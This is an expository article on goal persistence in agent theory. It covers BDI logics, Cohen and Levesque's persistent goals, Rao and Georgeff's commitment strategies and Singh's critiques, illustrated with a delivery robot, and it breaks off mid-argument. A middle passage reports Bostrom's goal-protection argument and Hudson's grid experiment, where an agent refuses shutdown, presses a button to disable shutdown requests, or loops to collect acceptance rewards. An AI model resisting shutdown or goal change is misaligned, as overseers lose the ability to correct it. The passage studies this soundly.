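# Goal persistence as a model of goal-directedness

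## What does it mean for an agent to persist in a goal?

Goal persistence is an agent's tendency to keep acting toward a state it prefers until it believes that the state has come about or cannot come about. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Philosophers treat this tendency as part of the theory of intention, and computer scientists have built it into logics and programming languages since around 1990.

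A delivery robot in an office building must take a parcel to room 12. It sets off down the east corridor and finds crates in the way. It backs up, works out that the west corridor also leads to room 12, and goes that way instead. A machine that could only replay a fixed route would stop at the crates or push against them.

The robot's *beliefs* are the information it holds about the world, right or wrong. It believes that the parcel is on the tray and that room 12 is on this floor, and until a moment ago it believed that the east corridor was clear. Its *goal* is a state of affairs, in this case the parcel being in room 12. A *plan* is a course of action meant to bring that state about, such as the route along the east corridor. An *intention* is a goal or course of action the robot has committed to, so that it does not reconsider the whole errand at every doorway.

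This vocabulary comes from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman formulated in the 1980s. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) describes the three attitudes as the informational, motivational and deliberative sides of agency. Desires are the least constrained of the three because they can conflict. For example, the robot might "desire" to deliver the parcel and to recharge, both immediately. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) uses the word "goal" only for mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen and believes it can achieve.

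### What makes something a goal

van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, wanted a definition wide enough for all the sorts of goal that agent programmers were using. Their first attempt made a goal a mental attitude that represents "preferred progressions" of a system. A progression is one way events could run: a sequence of states, together with the actions that lead from each state to the next. The system takes in the agent, its environment and any other agents. In some of the possible runs of the office building the parcel ends up in room 12, and those are the runs the robot prefers. The agent fulfils its goal, roughly, if the run that actually happens is one of them.

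An agent could meet this first definition by sitting still and hoping, so "Goal persistence as a model of goal-directedness" also requires that the progressions be ones that the agent "has chosen to put effort into bringing about". This clause separates a goal from a specification. A building manager might require every parcel to arrive within the hour, and an inspector could check the robot's log against that rule, but the rule alone doesn't make the robot deliver parcels. A goal is an attitude that the agent itself holds and uses in deciding what to do. The clause also matters for persistence, because persisting means keeping up an effort.

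In *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, Braubach and Pokahr argue that the clause is too strict, because an agent with no means of acting at the moment can still have the goal and may simply wait. Suppose room 12 is locked and the robot has no way in. If it lost the goal, it would not move when somebody opened the door, and in the meantime it might accept another errand that took the parcel out of the building. Braubach and Pokahr also point to "interest" goals, such as wanting one's football team to win, which the agent never expects to help achieve.

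The 2008 definition can accommodate the locked door. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues allow an agent to *suspend* a goal, and they still count it as a goal because the agent will resume it as soon as doing so is possible and useful. Effort in this sense includes remaining ready to act. The football supporter is harder to accommodate, but that case matters less here because a supporter who can do nothing has no pursuit to continue or abandon.

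Persistence in people is also better understood as readiness. *Resisting, recognizing, and returning*, a psychological review of persistence, describes everyday goal pursuit as episodic. It notes that people pause and resume many times, and that they sometimes fail to persist because they didn't act, without ever having given up. A gap in activity is therefore weak evidence that an agent has dropped its goal.

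### Reaching a state and keeping one

The robot's errand is an *achievement goal*, a goal to bring about a certain state once. A *maintenance goal* is a goal to keep a state in place. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) gives the example of a Mars rover. The rover drops the goal of performing a science experiment once it has done so, but it must always keep enough charge in its battery to get back to base.

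The phrase "until achieved" fits only the experiment. A thermostat that dropped its goal on success would shut off permanently the first time the room reached 20 degrees. The usual remedy is to suspend the goal and reactivate it when needed. In the scheme of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, the agent suspends a maintenance goal when it believes the condition holds, reactivates it when it believes the condition has failed, and never drops it. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) makes the same change to a formal logic, so that a satisfied maintenance goal reappears whenever something violates it.

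Such a goal is *reactive*, meaning that the agent waits for a problem to occur and then fixes it. This would be a poor policy for the rover, because by the time it notices that it has too little charge for the return journey, it may be unable to do anything about it. A *proactive* maintenance goal requires the agent to look ahead and sometimes to refrain from an action. This can conflict with an achievement goal. If driving on to the next rock would leave too little charge, Harland and colleagues consider it rational to suspend or abandon the trip.

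A maintenance goal can also have an end point. The robot may have to keep the parcel upright only until it is delivered. Some goals have no point of success. Molina (2020), in *What is an intelligent system?*, lists both goals that set a condition and preferences to optimise, such as making a journey as short as possible. A preference for a shorter journey ranks the available routes, but it does not specify when the agent has finished.

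### Plans, habits and protected goals

An observer can easily confuse persisting in a goal with persisting in a plan. When the robot turned away from the crates, it gave up a plan but kept its goal. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues build this distinction into the rules of their model. If an agent cannot carry out the next step of its plan, it may drop the plan, but the goal stays active and the agent looks for a new plan. The agent also keeps the goal and looks for a new plan if it completes the old one without reaching the desired state. This requires the program to store the goal as a state to reach (a *declarative* goal) and not merely as actions to perform (a *procedural* goal).

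Conversely, an agent can persist in a plan after someone else has achieved its goal. In one version of the achievement goal in the same model, the agent checks for success only after it has completed its current plan. If a porter lifted the parcel off the tray halfway and took it to room 12, a robot built that way would still roll on to room 12 with an empty tray.

Psychologists have developed tests to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes in whether it causes its outcome and in how much that outcome is worth to the agent. A rat that presses a lever for food should press less once the lever no longer produces food, or once the rat no longer wants the food. After very long training, rats often keep pressing, and researchers have taken this as the mark of a habit.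 Balleine and Dezfouli warn that failing the test does not prove an action is habitual, because an animal or person may fail through confusion or forgetfulness while a goal still controls the behaviour.

A recent experiment supports this warning. In earlier studies with food rewards, many volunteers kept pressing keys for a food they had just eaten their fill of, and some researchers concluded that a single day of training had given them a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the volunteers still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar task with 107 students but used money, so that the unwanted outcome meant a loss. Most of the students adjusted their behaviour. Those who did not were disproportionately people for whom the outcome had not really lost its value, and habit-like pressing was more common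 among students who had misunderstood the instructions. Behaviour that looks like mindless repetition may therefore be the pursuit of a goal that the observer wrongly thinks is gone. Likewise, if the robot keeps driving to room 12 after the recipient has cancelled the order, it may be running a fixed routine, or it may never have received the cancellation.

Finally, an agent can *protect* its goal, which means acting to stop anyone from changing it. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a motive to do this because it is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. He restricts the argument to final goals, those the agent has for their own sake, since an intelligent agent revises its subgoals all the time. If the office manager wants to redirect the robot to room 15, a robot that merely persists takes the new instruction and goes,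 while one that protects its goal might stay out of the manager's reach.

An agent can pursue a goal without protecting it from change, although the motive to protect it is common. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows this with a simulated agent on a grid, treating shutdown as the extreme case of having one's goal changed. To reach its target, the agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. With its original reward, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent detours to press the button first, and if the designer rewards acceptance, it loops back to trigger more requests. Hudson's solution scores each move by what it would be worth if the agent were going to refuse shutdown, and adds a small fixed bonus for accepting. Pressing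 the button then gains the agent nothing and delays it, so it takes the direct path and shuts down when asked.

### Stopping depends on belief

An agent can decide whether to drop a goal only on the basis of its beliefs. In GOAL, a programming language for agents, an agent that has not been told to drop a goal does so only if it believes it has achieved the goal. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* explains that beliefs are all the information the agent has to decide with. The same is true when an agent drops a goal because it is impossible or no longer relevant. Molina's example is a delivery robot that learns that nobody needs the package any more. The robot can act on this information only once it has received it.

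An agent with false beliefs may therefore stop at the wrong time. Our robot might stop too early because it misreads a door number, leaves the parcel at room 21 and records a success, or because it mistakes a cleaner's trolley for a permanent wall and gives up on a delivery it could have made five minutes later. It might stop too late because a faulty tray sensor still reports a load after the porter has delivered the parcel, or because it has not detected that builders have bricked up room 12 and keeps trying one corridor after another. The robot follows its rule in all four cases, so none of them is a failure of persistence. The remedy is a better sensor or a better map, not a stronger or weaker commitment.

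Designers generally accept the risk. Harland and colleagues, for instance, assume that an agent's beliefs are generally true but not guaranteed to be. Logicians sometimes make a stronger assumption. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, call an agent *competent* about a proposition if the proposition is true whenever the agent believes it. A robot competent about the proposition that the delivery has been made would never record a false success. But it might still fail to notice a true success, and so carry on too long. It might also wrongly believe that the delivery is impossible, because that is a different proposition.

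### Four logical operators

Formal accounts of persistence are based on four operators that apply to statements. In the table, *p* and *q* stand for any statements about the world.

| Operator | Usual symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| believes | BEL | *p* is true in every situation the agent regards as possible | The robot believes that the parcel is in room 12 |
| eventually | ◇ | *p* is true now or at some later moment | Eventually the parcel is in room 12 |
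| always | □ | *p* is true now and at every later moment | The battery always has enough charge |
| until | U | *p* stays true up to the moment when *q* becomes true | The parcel stays upright until it is in room 12 |

An achievement goal is a preference for runs in which *p* is eventually true, and a maintenance goal is a preference for runs in which *p* is always true. A reactive maintenance goal is weaker because it allows *p* to be false for a time. It is a preference for runs in which, whenever *p* is false, *p* eventually becomes true.

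If the robot thinks the parcel may or may not have arrived, it believes neither that it has arrived nor that it has not. If the robot may stop only when it believes it has succeeded or believes that it cannot, then it may not stop merely because it is unsure. "Cannot" combines the operators "always" and "not", so to believe *p* impossible is to believe that always not *p*. The order of the operators also matters. "The robot believes that eventually the parcel is in room 12" describes what the robot believes now, while "eventually the robot believes that the parcel is in room 12" describes a later moment at which it may stop.

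"*p* until *q*" has two readings. The strict reading requires *q* to become true at some point. Rao and Georgeff use the weak reading, which also allows *p* to stay true for ever if *q* never becomes true. Under the weak reading, a robot that circles the building for ever with an upright parcel has kept the parcel upright until delivery. The same two readings apply to commitment, where *p* is the agent keeping its goal and *q* is the agent coming to believe that it may stop. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque made those stopping conditions explicit and used them to formally define a persistent goal.

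## How is a persistent goal defined in logic?

Cohen and Levesque presented their 1990 theory as a study of the "rational balance" among an agent's beliefs, goals, actions and intentions. They wanted to specify how artificial agents should behave and to approximate how people behave. They built intention up from belief and choice, with the persistent goal as the middle step, whereas most later logics of agency treat intention as a basic notion with its own operator.

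The theory is still the usual starting point for formal work on intention. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) extended it to teams whose members commit jointly to a goal, and other researchers drew on it for industrial robots and for software that coordinates groups of agents. *Individual and Collective Intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini, 2009), a summer-school course, calls the 1990 work a mandatory reference that few people have applied.

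### Belief and choice

The logic represents a possible world as a timeline, an endless sequence of moments with one event between each moment and the next. The agent believes whatever is true in all the timelines it regards as possible, and it *chooses* whatever is true in all the timelines it prefers. Cohen and Levesque wrote the operator for choosing as GOAL. Creel and colleagues rename it CHOOSE, which distinguishes it from goals in the fuller sense.

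An agent can prefer only timelines that it regards as possible. Logicians call this condition *realism*, and because of it the delivery robot cannot choose a delivery that it believes will never happen. Oddly, realism also means that if the robot is certain that the sun will set this evening, it "chooses" the sunset, because the sun sets in every timeline it prefers. The robot can choose the sunset in this sense without wanting it or doing anything to bring it about.

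### The definition clause by clause

The definition needs two more operators. LATER *p* means that *p* is false now but true at some later moment. BEFORE (*p*, *q*) means that if *q* ever becomes true, *p* has become true by then. Let *p* stand for "the parcel is in room 12". The robot has a persistent goal that *p* when all the formulas in this table are true of it.

| Clause | Formula | For the robot |
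|---|---|---|
| Choice | CHOOSE (LATER *p*) | In every future the robot prefers, the parcel is not yet in room 12 but gets there |
| Belief | BEL ¬*p* | The robot believes that the parcel is not in room 12 now |
| Before | BEFORE (BEL *p* ∨ BEL □¬*p*, ¬CHOOSE (LATER *p*)) | If the robot ever gives up its choice, it has by then come to believe that the parcel is in room 12 or that it never will be |

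The choice and belief clauses together define an achievement goal. The choice clause leaves the route open, because the robot can take the east corridor in some preferred timelines and the west corridor in others. Crates in the east corridor rule out some of these timelines without affecting the choice.

The belief clause prevents the robot from aiming at something it thinks it has already done, but it is too strict. Suppose the robot learns that a porter may have taken the parcel to room 12. It no longer believes that the parcel is somewhere else, so under the definition it no longer has a persistent goal, even though the before clause still requires it to keep its choice. Herzig and Lorini found another difficulty. An agent's goal could be that *p* is true and that the agent does not believe *p*, as when someone hopes to be cured without ever finding out. The agent could never believe that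 it had achieved this goal, so it would never abandon it as achieved.

Herzig and Lorini therefore rewrite the achievement goal so that the agent does not yet believe *p* and chooses to believe *p* eventually. A robot that is unsure whether it has delivered a parcel then keeps its goal until it has checked. The drawback is that a false belief also satisfies this choice, as when a faulty sensor convinces the robot that it has delivered the parcel.

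The "before" clause is about the agent's future, whereas the other two describe its present state of mind. Two robots could have identical beliefs and choices at noon. If a technician wipes the errand from one robot's memory at one o'clock and the other delivers its parcel, only the second had a persistent goal at noon. An agent can therefore be wrong about its own commitments, as Creel pointed out in his 2005 thesis, the first version of the work by Creel and colleagues. In *Intentions* (1994), the computer scientist Munindar Singh makes the broader criticism that the definition confuses what an intention is with a policy for revising intentions.

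BEFORE, like the weak reading of "until", allows an agent to pursue a goal forever, because an agent that never gives up its choice satisfies the clause automatically. Cohen and Levesque ruled this out with a separate assumption, *no infinite persistence*, under which every agent eventually stops choosing that *p* be true later.

### Adding a reason to stop

With only two ways out, the robot would have to go on trying to deliver a parcel that nobody wants any more. Cohen and Levesque therefore defined a relativised goal, which the agent may also drop when its reason for having the goal no longer holds. In the notation of Herzig and Lorini, this adds an escape condition *q* to the before clause:

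BEFORE (BEL *p* ∨ BEL □¬*p* ∨ *q*, ¬CHOOSE (LATER *p*))

For the robot, *q* might be "the robot believes that the recipient has cancelled the order". Herzig and Lorini justify the addition by noting that agents often adopt one goal for the sake of another. If the robot is carrying a contract to room 12 for a signature and the recipient signs a copy downstairs, the delivery no longer has a purpose, even though it is neither complete nor impossible.

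The logic does not restrict *q*, so the strength of the commitment depends on which *q* the designer chooses. If *q* is "the building is on fire", the robot holds its goal almost as firmly as before. If *q* is something that is always true, the before clause excludes nothing and every achievement goal counts as persistent.

Singh (1991) argues in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* that even the relativised version makes goals too hard to give up. His example is Joe, who intends to go to Mars and then realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. Joe has not reached Mars, and he does not believe that getting there is impossible. He wanted to go so that he would appear in the history books as a pioneer, and he still wants that. None of the conditions for dropping the goal is met, yet it seems quite reasonable for Joe to drop it.

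A defender could add to the escape condition that Joe may stop when he believes the trip is too expensive. Singh thinks the rule then amounts to "intend something as long as it is useful to do so". Nobody would deny that rule, but it requires the agent to weigh benefits against drawbacks at every moment, which is work that intentions were supposed to spare a limited agent. Singh instead proposes giving each intention a budget of effort, based on how much the agent expects to gain from it, and having the agent reconsider only once it has used up the budget. The Mars example shows that the definition doesn't allow for ordinary changes of mind, but this is less of a problem for a specification of robots, whose designers can list the acceptable reasons for stopping in advance.

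### From persistent goals to intentions

A persistent goal need not involve the agent's own actions. The robot could have a persistent goal that the parcel be in room 12, whether the robot or a porter takes it there. Cohen and Levesque define an intention as an agent's persistent goal to have knowingly done something itself.

An intention to perform an action *a* is a persistent goal to have done *a* immediately after the agent believed it was about to do *a*. An intention to bring about a state *p* is a persistent goal to have performed some sequence of events that ended in *p*. Just before starting, the agent must have believed it was about to do something that would lead to *p*, and must not have ruled out the sequence that actually occurred.

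The requirement of prior belief deals with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man intends to kill his uncle. He becomes so agitated while driving to his uncle's house that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He brought about the state he wanted, but he did not believe he was about to do so, and most people would agree that he did not carry out his intention.

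Herzig and Lorini consider the definition still incomplete because it does not require the action to *cause* the result. Under it, someone who knows that they always have breakfast just before sunrise can intend the sunrise by intending to have breakfast. They also report an objection that the definition is too narrow, since an agent may intend a result that it plans to achieve by asking somebody else to act.

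People do not normally intend every effect they foresee. In Bratman's example, a bomber pilot intends to destroy a munitions plant and knows that the school next door will also blow up, but does not intend to blow up the school. In the theory, foreseen effects appear in every timeline the agent prefers, because of realism, but they usually fail the before clause. Suppose the robot believes that its wheels will wear out the carpet. If it later learns that they won't, it stops choosing the wear at once, without believing that the carpet has worn out or that it never will, so the wear was not a persistent goal. But if the robot goes on expecting the wear until the carpet is ruined, the wear meets every clause. Creel and colleagues accept that some of the problem remains in their own version.

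### Bratman's three roles for intentions

Cohen and Levesque tested their definition against the roles that Bratman assigned to intentions. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) summarise these roles in their lecture slides: intentions pose problems for the agent to solve, they filter out conflicting intentions, and agents track whether their intentions succeed and tend to try again after failing.

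The robot's intention to deliver the parcel poses the problem of how to get it there. In the theory, the robot cannot fulfil the intention until it believes it is about to do something that will work, so it needs a plan. But no clause sets a time by which it must start looking for one.

Intentions screen out conflicting options because an agent's choices must be consistent with its beliefs. Suppose the robot intends to deliver the parcel and is certain that dropping it down the rubbish chute would make delivery permanently impossible. Creel and colleagues prove, for their version of intention, that the robot cannot intend to drop the parcel down the chute and deliver it afterwards. To intend this, it would have to believe both that the delivery will happen and that it won't.

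The before clause accounts for the third role. Suppose the robot takes the lift to the wrong floor and finds no room 12, but believes that the parcel has not arrived and that delivery is still possible. Neither condition for dropping the goal is true, so the robot must keep choosing delivery. However, the clause only keeps the goal in place. To make another attempt, the robot must also come to believe that some new course of action will work, and Creel and colleagues note that trying again depends on the ability to form such a plan.

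### Does persistence guarantee success?

Cohen and Levesque proved a theorem that they called "from persistence to eventualities". It has three premises:

1. The agent has a persistent goal that *p*.
2. The agent is always competent about *p*, so that whenever it believes *p*, *p* is true.
3. The agent will not come to believe that *p* is impossible before it drops the goal.

These premises imply that *p* eventually becomes true. By the assumption of no infinite persistence, the agent drops its goal at some point. The before clause requires that it first come to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true. The third premise rules out the second belief, so the agent has come to believe *p*. By competence, that belief was correct, so *p* was true at that moment.

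Neither the premises nor the proof of this theorem mentions an action, so the theorem does not show that an agent succeeds by continuing to try. In a 1992 critique, quoted in Creel's thesis, Singh used the example of Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, being on top of Mount Everest. Singh could adopt this as a persistent goal, never come to believe it impossible, and be competent to recognise whether it was true. By the theorem, Kohl would then reach the summit, even if neither man had tried to get him there and Kohl had never heard of the goal. Likewise, a robot that sat on its charger all day with the parcel on its tray could satisfy every premise, and the theorem would imply that the parcel reaches room 12.

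A partial defence is that having a persistent goal is harder than Singh makes it sound, because the before clause restricts what the agent does in the future. Suppose that Kohl never climbs Everest and that Singh eventually loses interest, without ever thinking the climb impossible. Singh has then violated the before clause, so by definition his wish was never a persistent goal, and the theorem does not imply that Kohl climbs Everest.

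This defence preserves the logic but weakens the theory. Whether an idle wisher has a persistent goal now depends on whether the wish happens to come true, and the theorem gives no information about what an agent must do to succeed.

Singh blamed the result partly on the assumption of no infinite persistence, and Creel's thesis drops that assumption to block the theorem. But the proof works without the assumption, because the third premise already states that the agent drops its goal. In Cohen and Levesque's notation, that premise denies a BEFORE formula, and denying BEFORE (*a*, *b*) asserts that *b* happens and that *a* has not happened by then. The trouble comes from the before clause, which allows an agent to drop its goal only after reaching certain beliefs. If those beliefs have to be true, an agent can satisfy the clause and drop its goal only if the world has made them true.

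*Combining Intentions and Know-How* (Singh, 1994) states the complaint as "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence." Singh's success theorem requires an agent to intend a result, know how to achieve it, and act on that knowledge. A man who intends to swim across a river will not do so if he walks away from the bank, or if he only knows how to cross by bridge. This account does not need to assume that agents eventually drop their goals. That follows if agents drop an intention once it has succeeded, because an agent that knows how to achieve what it intends and acts on that knowledge will eventually succeed.

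Know-how is also a strict requirement, because it means that the agent can force the result whatever happens along the way. Singh admits that he cannot guarantee even that he will drive to work, since the car may break down, and he limits the theorem to normal conditions. His theory still includes persistence. In his final chapter, *Conclusions and Future Work*, he writes that agents who know how to achieve what they intend can succeed if they act on their intentions, use their know-how and persist for long enough.

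### Repeated actions and interleaved plans

Singh's 1992 critique raised two further objections, both about intentions to perform actions. Suppose the robot rings the bell at room 12, nobody answers, and it wants to ring again straight away. The theory defines an intention to ring as a persistent goal to have just knowingly rung. The belief clause requires the robot to believe that it has not just done this, but it has, and it believes that it has. It therefore cannot intend the second ring. It could still ring again, but the theory would not count the action as intentional.

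The other objection concerns an agent with several intentions at once. Singh describes a waiter who has an order for tea and an order for coffee. He picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, because the choice depends on which one is ready and whether someone is blocking one of the pots. He then pours coffee and serves it. Under the definition, he fulfills his intention to serve coffee only if he believed beforehand that he was about to carry out the whole sequence of picking up a cup, pouring coffee and taking it to the table. He had no such belief, so he has not fulfilled his intention, even though the customer has the coffee.

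Creel's thesis replies that the waiter can still *have* both intentions, since he may expect to carry out each sequence knowingly later. This is correct, but it does not cover the coffee he has just served. Most real work is like the waiter's. For example, a robot with parcels for rooms 12 and 15 may set off down a shared corridor before it has settled which room to visit first.

### The repair by Creel, Menzel and Ioerger

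Creel and colleagues keep the persistent goal as it was and change the definition of intention. They distinguish a *weak* intention, which concerns the future, from a *strong* intention, which concerns what the agent is doing now. In simplified form:

- An agent weakly intends *p* if it has a persistent goal to have done something itself that ends with *p* true.
- An agent strongly intends *p* if it weakly intends *p* and also believes, of some particular sequence of actions, that it is now about to perform it and that *p* will result.

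The waiter can weakly intend to serve both drinks while he picks up the cup. He forms a strong intention to serve coffee when he commits to pouring it. No "before" clause restricts the agent's belief about the particular sequence of actions, so the agent may change its plan whenever conditions change while keeping the persistent goal.

For repeated actions, they add that an agent must always intend an action together with an outcome. A lumberjack who strikes a tree twice intends a deeper cut with the second blow than with the first. Someone who rings an alarm twice intends the second ring to warn the people within earshot at that time. Similarly, the robot can intend to ring again to alert a recipient whom the first ring did not alert. It would have no reason to ring again if the first ring had already achieved everything it wanted from the second.

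These changes answer the objections about the bell and the waiter but have a minor drawback. An agent can fulfil a weak intention by accident, because weak intentions do not require the agent to know in advance what it will do. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that the man who runs over his uncle fulfils his weak intention to kill him. He has no strong intention to kill him that way, because he does not expect the accident.

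To address the problem of success without action, they add an assumption of *no infinite deferral*. If an agent has a persistent goal that *p*, and will not come to believe *p* impossible before dropping the goal, then at some point it strongly intends *p*. The robot on its charger can no longer have a persistent goal of delivering the parcel unless it eventually believes that it is carrying out a plan to deliver it. The assumption applies at every moment, so after a failed attempt the robot must try again if it still has the goal and will not come to believe delivery impossible before dropping it.

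This is an improvement, since persistence now implies some attempt to act. But there is no deadline, so a robot that waits ten years before its first attempt satisfies the assumption. The assumption is also too strong. Suppose a porter delivers the parcel while the robot is still charging, and the robot notices and drops its goal. Because the robot never believed delivery was impossible, the assumption requires it to strongly intend, at some later time, to get the parcel to room 12, where the parcel already is. Creel and colleagues make an exception when other people's interference makes an agent's goal impossible, but not when other people achieve the goal.

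A strong intention also requires the agent to be certain that its present course of action will succeed, in every future it regards as possible. A robot that thinks crates might block its way around the next corner therefore has only a weak intention for most of its journey, and may form a strong one only as it sets the parcel down. Bratman thought that an agent could intend something without believing that it would succeed, and Singh's *Intentions* treats this as a basic property of intention, but only the weak form has it.

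The repair ensures that the agent acts, but success still does not follow from persistence and effort alone. Creel and colleagues derive success only for an agent whose belief that its plan will work is correct. This brings them close to Singh's position, because an agent that is reliably right about which of its plans will work has something very like know-how.

### Deriving persistence instead of defining it

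Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin published a simplified version of the theory in 2004 that removes the quantifiers over objects and sequences of events. Creel and colleagues describe the result as a sound and complete propositional logic, meaning that its rules prove exactly the formulas true in all its models. Herzig and Longin also define intention without mentioning actions, which Creel and colleagues reject because they regard action as essential to intention.

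In their 2009 course, Herzig and Lorini go further and drop the before clause. They describe how beliefs and choices change when an event occurs, and assume that the agent does not forget. If the agent prefers only futures in which a certain result follows the event, and the event then happens, the agent continues to choose that result. From this they prove that an achievement goal survives any event that the agent's choices had not ruled out, unless the event leads the agent to believe that it has achieved the goal. Persistence therefore follows from how the agent updates its state of mind. This answers Singh's complaint that the original definition mixed the meaning of intention with a rule for revising it.

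They also require that an agent intend a result only if it believes that other agents, including nature, will not bring the result about without it. With this condition, the robot no longer counts as intending the sunset, and it does not intend a delivery that it expects the porter to make anyway.

The proof of persistence requires that the agent's choices had allowed for the event. If the corridor was clear in every future the robot preferred, the theorem does not apply when the robot meets the crates. Herzig and Lorini leave such cases to separate procedures for revising beliefs and goals, so what happens to the goal after a surprise depends on the revision rule the robot's designer chooses.

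## When may an agent give up a goal?

In their 1991 logic, Rao and Georgeff made the rule for giving up an intention a separate part of the theory. Following Bratman, they treated intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal, and they gave it its own operator, INTEND. INTEND expresses what an agent is committed to now. A further axiom, which they called a *commitment strategy*, determines how long the commitment must last. A designer can therefore change the strategy without changing what "intend" means.

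### A future that branches

A possible world is a single timeline in Cohen and Levesque's logic, but a tree with one past and many futures in Rao and Georgeff's. The branches represent what the robot can choose, so when the delivery robot reaches a junction, one branch starts with a turn east and another with a turn west. If the robot is unsure whether the lift works, it considers two separate trees possible, one with a working lift and one with a broken lift. The trees also record failed attempts, because a thief who tries to rob a bank and fails leaves the world in a different state from one who succeeds or never tries.

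Two new operators apply to these trees. A statement is *optional* if it is true on at least one branch leading from the present moment, and *inevitable* if it is true on every such branch. So "optional ◇*p*" means that *p* can still come about, and "inevitable ◇*p*" means that *p* will come about whatever happens.

Each tree that the agent believes possible contains a smaller tree of futures that it wants, which in turn contains a tree, often smaller still, of futures that it has committed to. If the robot intends to deliver the parcel, then delivery is one of its goals and it believes delivery is an option. Rao and Georgeff call the link between goals and beliefs *strong realism*.

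The robot need not have as a goal everything it believes will happen. It can be certain that the sun will set, for example, without having the sunset as a goal. It can also always expect its wheels to wear out the carpet as a side effect without intending the wear, which Cohen and Levesque's theory could not guarantee. The drawback is that some of the trees representing the robot's goals may match nothing it believes possible. One such tree might include a building where its wheels do no damage.

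### Three commitment strategies

The strategies apply to an intention that *p* inevitably come about, which means that the agent has committed itself to futures that all lead to *p*. They share one form, in which "release" stands for the condition under which the agent may stop:

INTEND (inevitable ◇*p*) → inevitable (INTEND (inevitable ◇*p*) U release)

| Strategy | Release condition | The agent keeps its intention until |
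|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL *p* | it believes that *p* is true |
| Single-minded | BEL *p* ∨ ¬BEL (optional ◇*p*) | it believes that *p* is true, or no longer believes that *p* is an option |
| Open-minded | BEL *p* ∨ ¬GOAL (optional ◇*p*) | it believes that *p* is true, or no longer has *p* as a goal |

Suppose three robots, one of each kind, are each taking a parcel to room 12. They find crates blocking the east corridor, but the west corridor is open, so none of them may give up the goal. Then the recipient cancels the order. The open-minded robot gives up the goal, but the other two continue to room 12 and find that builders have permanently bricked it up. The single-minded robot then gives up. The blind robot keeps looking for a way in, and it will stop only if it comes to believe, wrongly, that its parcel is in room 12.

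Besides keeping its goal, the blind robot has to refuse to believe in the wall. In this logic, an agent can intend something only if it believes it is an option, so a robot that accepted that nobody could ever enter the room would have to stop intending the delivery, which its strategy forbids. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes the strategies in these terms. A blind agent denies any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments, a single-minded agent accepts changes in its beliefs, and an open-minded agent accepts changes in both. The single-minded robot therefore ignored the cancellation by refusing to let the news change its desires.

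Open-minded commitment is the most permissive of the three, because an agent that no longer believes *p* is an option cannot have *p* as a goal. It also handles Singh's example of Joe, who may drop his trip to Mars as soon as it is no longer one of his goals, even though he still wants to be famous.

However, open-minded commitment has no rule about when an agent may drop a goal, so the commitment is only as firm as the agent's goals. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) imagine a household robot, Bobby, whose owner sends it out for beer. On the way it meets the owner's partner, who tells it to go home and clean, and before it starts mopping, a friend asks it to clear snow off a car. If Bobby replaces its old goal with each new order, it still satisfies open-minded commitment, even though it never brings the beer.

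Designers have used single-minded commitment in working systems. *BDI Agents* describes OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, in which one program works out the landing order. The program keeps to its schedule until it believes all the aircraft have landed in that order, or until it no longer believes the next aircraft can meet its landing time. If the wind changes but every aircraft can still arrive on time, the program does not work out a new schedule.

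### Does commitment lead to success?

Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that they call *no infinite deferral*:

INTEND *p* → inevitable ◇¬INTEND *p*

Under this axiom, the agent eventually gives up its intention on every branch. This resembles Cohen and Levesque's assumption of no infinite persistence. (Creel and colleagues later used the name "no infinite deferral" for a different assumption, that an agent eventually acts.) As written, the axiom also forces agents to abandon maintenance goals, such as keeping a battery charged. Rao and Georgeff suggest that a designer who wants to avoid this could restrict the axiom to intentions to act.

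Their Theorem 1 states that a blind agent that intends *p* will inevitably come to believe *p*. Because the strategies use a weak "until", blind commitment requires that on every branch the agent either believes *p* at some point or keeps its intention forever. The axiom of no infinite deferral rules out the second case, so the agent comes to believe *p* on every branch.

The other strategies let an agent give up in more cases, so the theorem needs an extra premise to rule those cases out. The same conclusion holds for a single-minded agent if it keeps believing that *p* is an option until it believes that *p* is true. For an open-minded agent, the premise is that *p* remains a goal until the agent believes that *p* is true. Under Theorem 2, if the agent's beliefs are also true, *p* actually comes about.

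Theorem 1 implies that the blind robot will eventually believe it has put the parcel in the bricked-up room, even though nobody can enter it. A robot with only true beliefs therefore could not satisfy the axioms in that building.

Rao and Georgeff thought their own theorems were less useful than one would like, for two reasons. First, the proofs of Theorems 1 and 2 never use the logic's axiom that an agent will attempt a single basic action if it intends to do it now. The result is therefore the same whether or not the agent acts intentionally. Singh made a similar complaint against Cohen and Levesque a year later, using the example of Helmut Kohl on Mount Everest. Second, the agent has no way to enforce the extra premises. For example, whether a robot will go on believing that it can reach room 12 depends partly on what the builders do.

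Theorem 3 replaces the extra premise for single-minded agents with two conditions on how the agent behaves. It must intend some basic action at every moment, so that everything it does is intentional. It must also *preserve* its beliefs over those actions, which means that if it believes that something will hold after an action, it still believes it once it has acted. The argument then runs as follows:

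1. The robot intends the delivery, so it believes now that delivery is an option.
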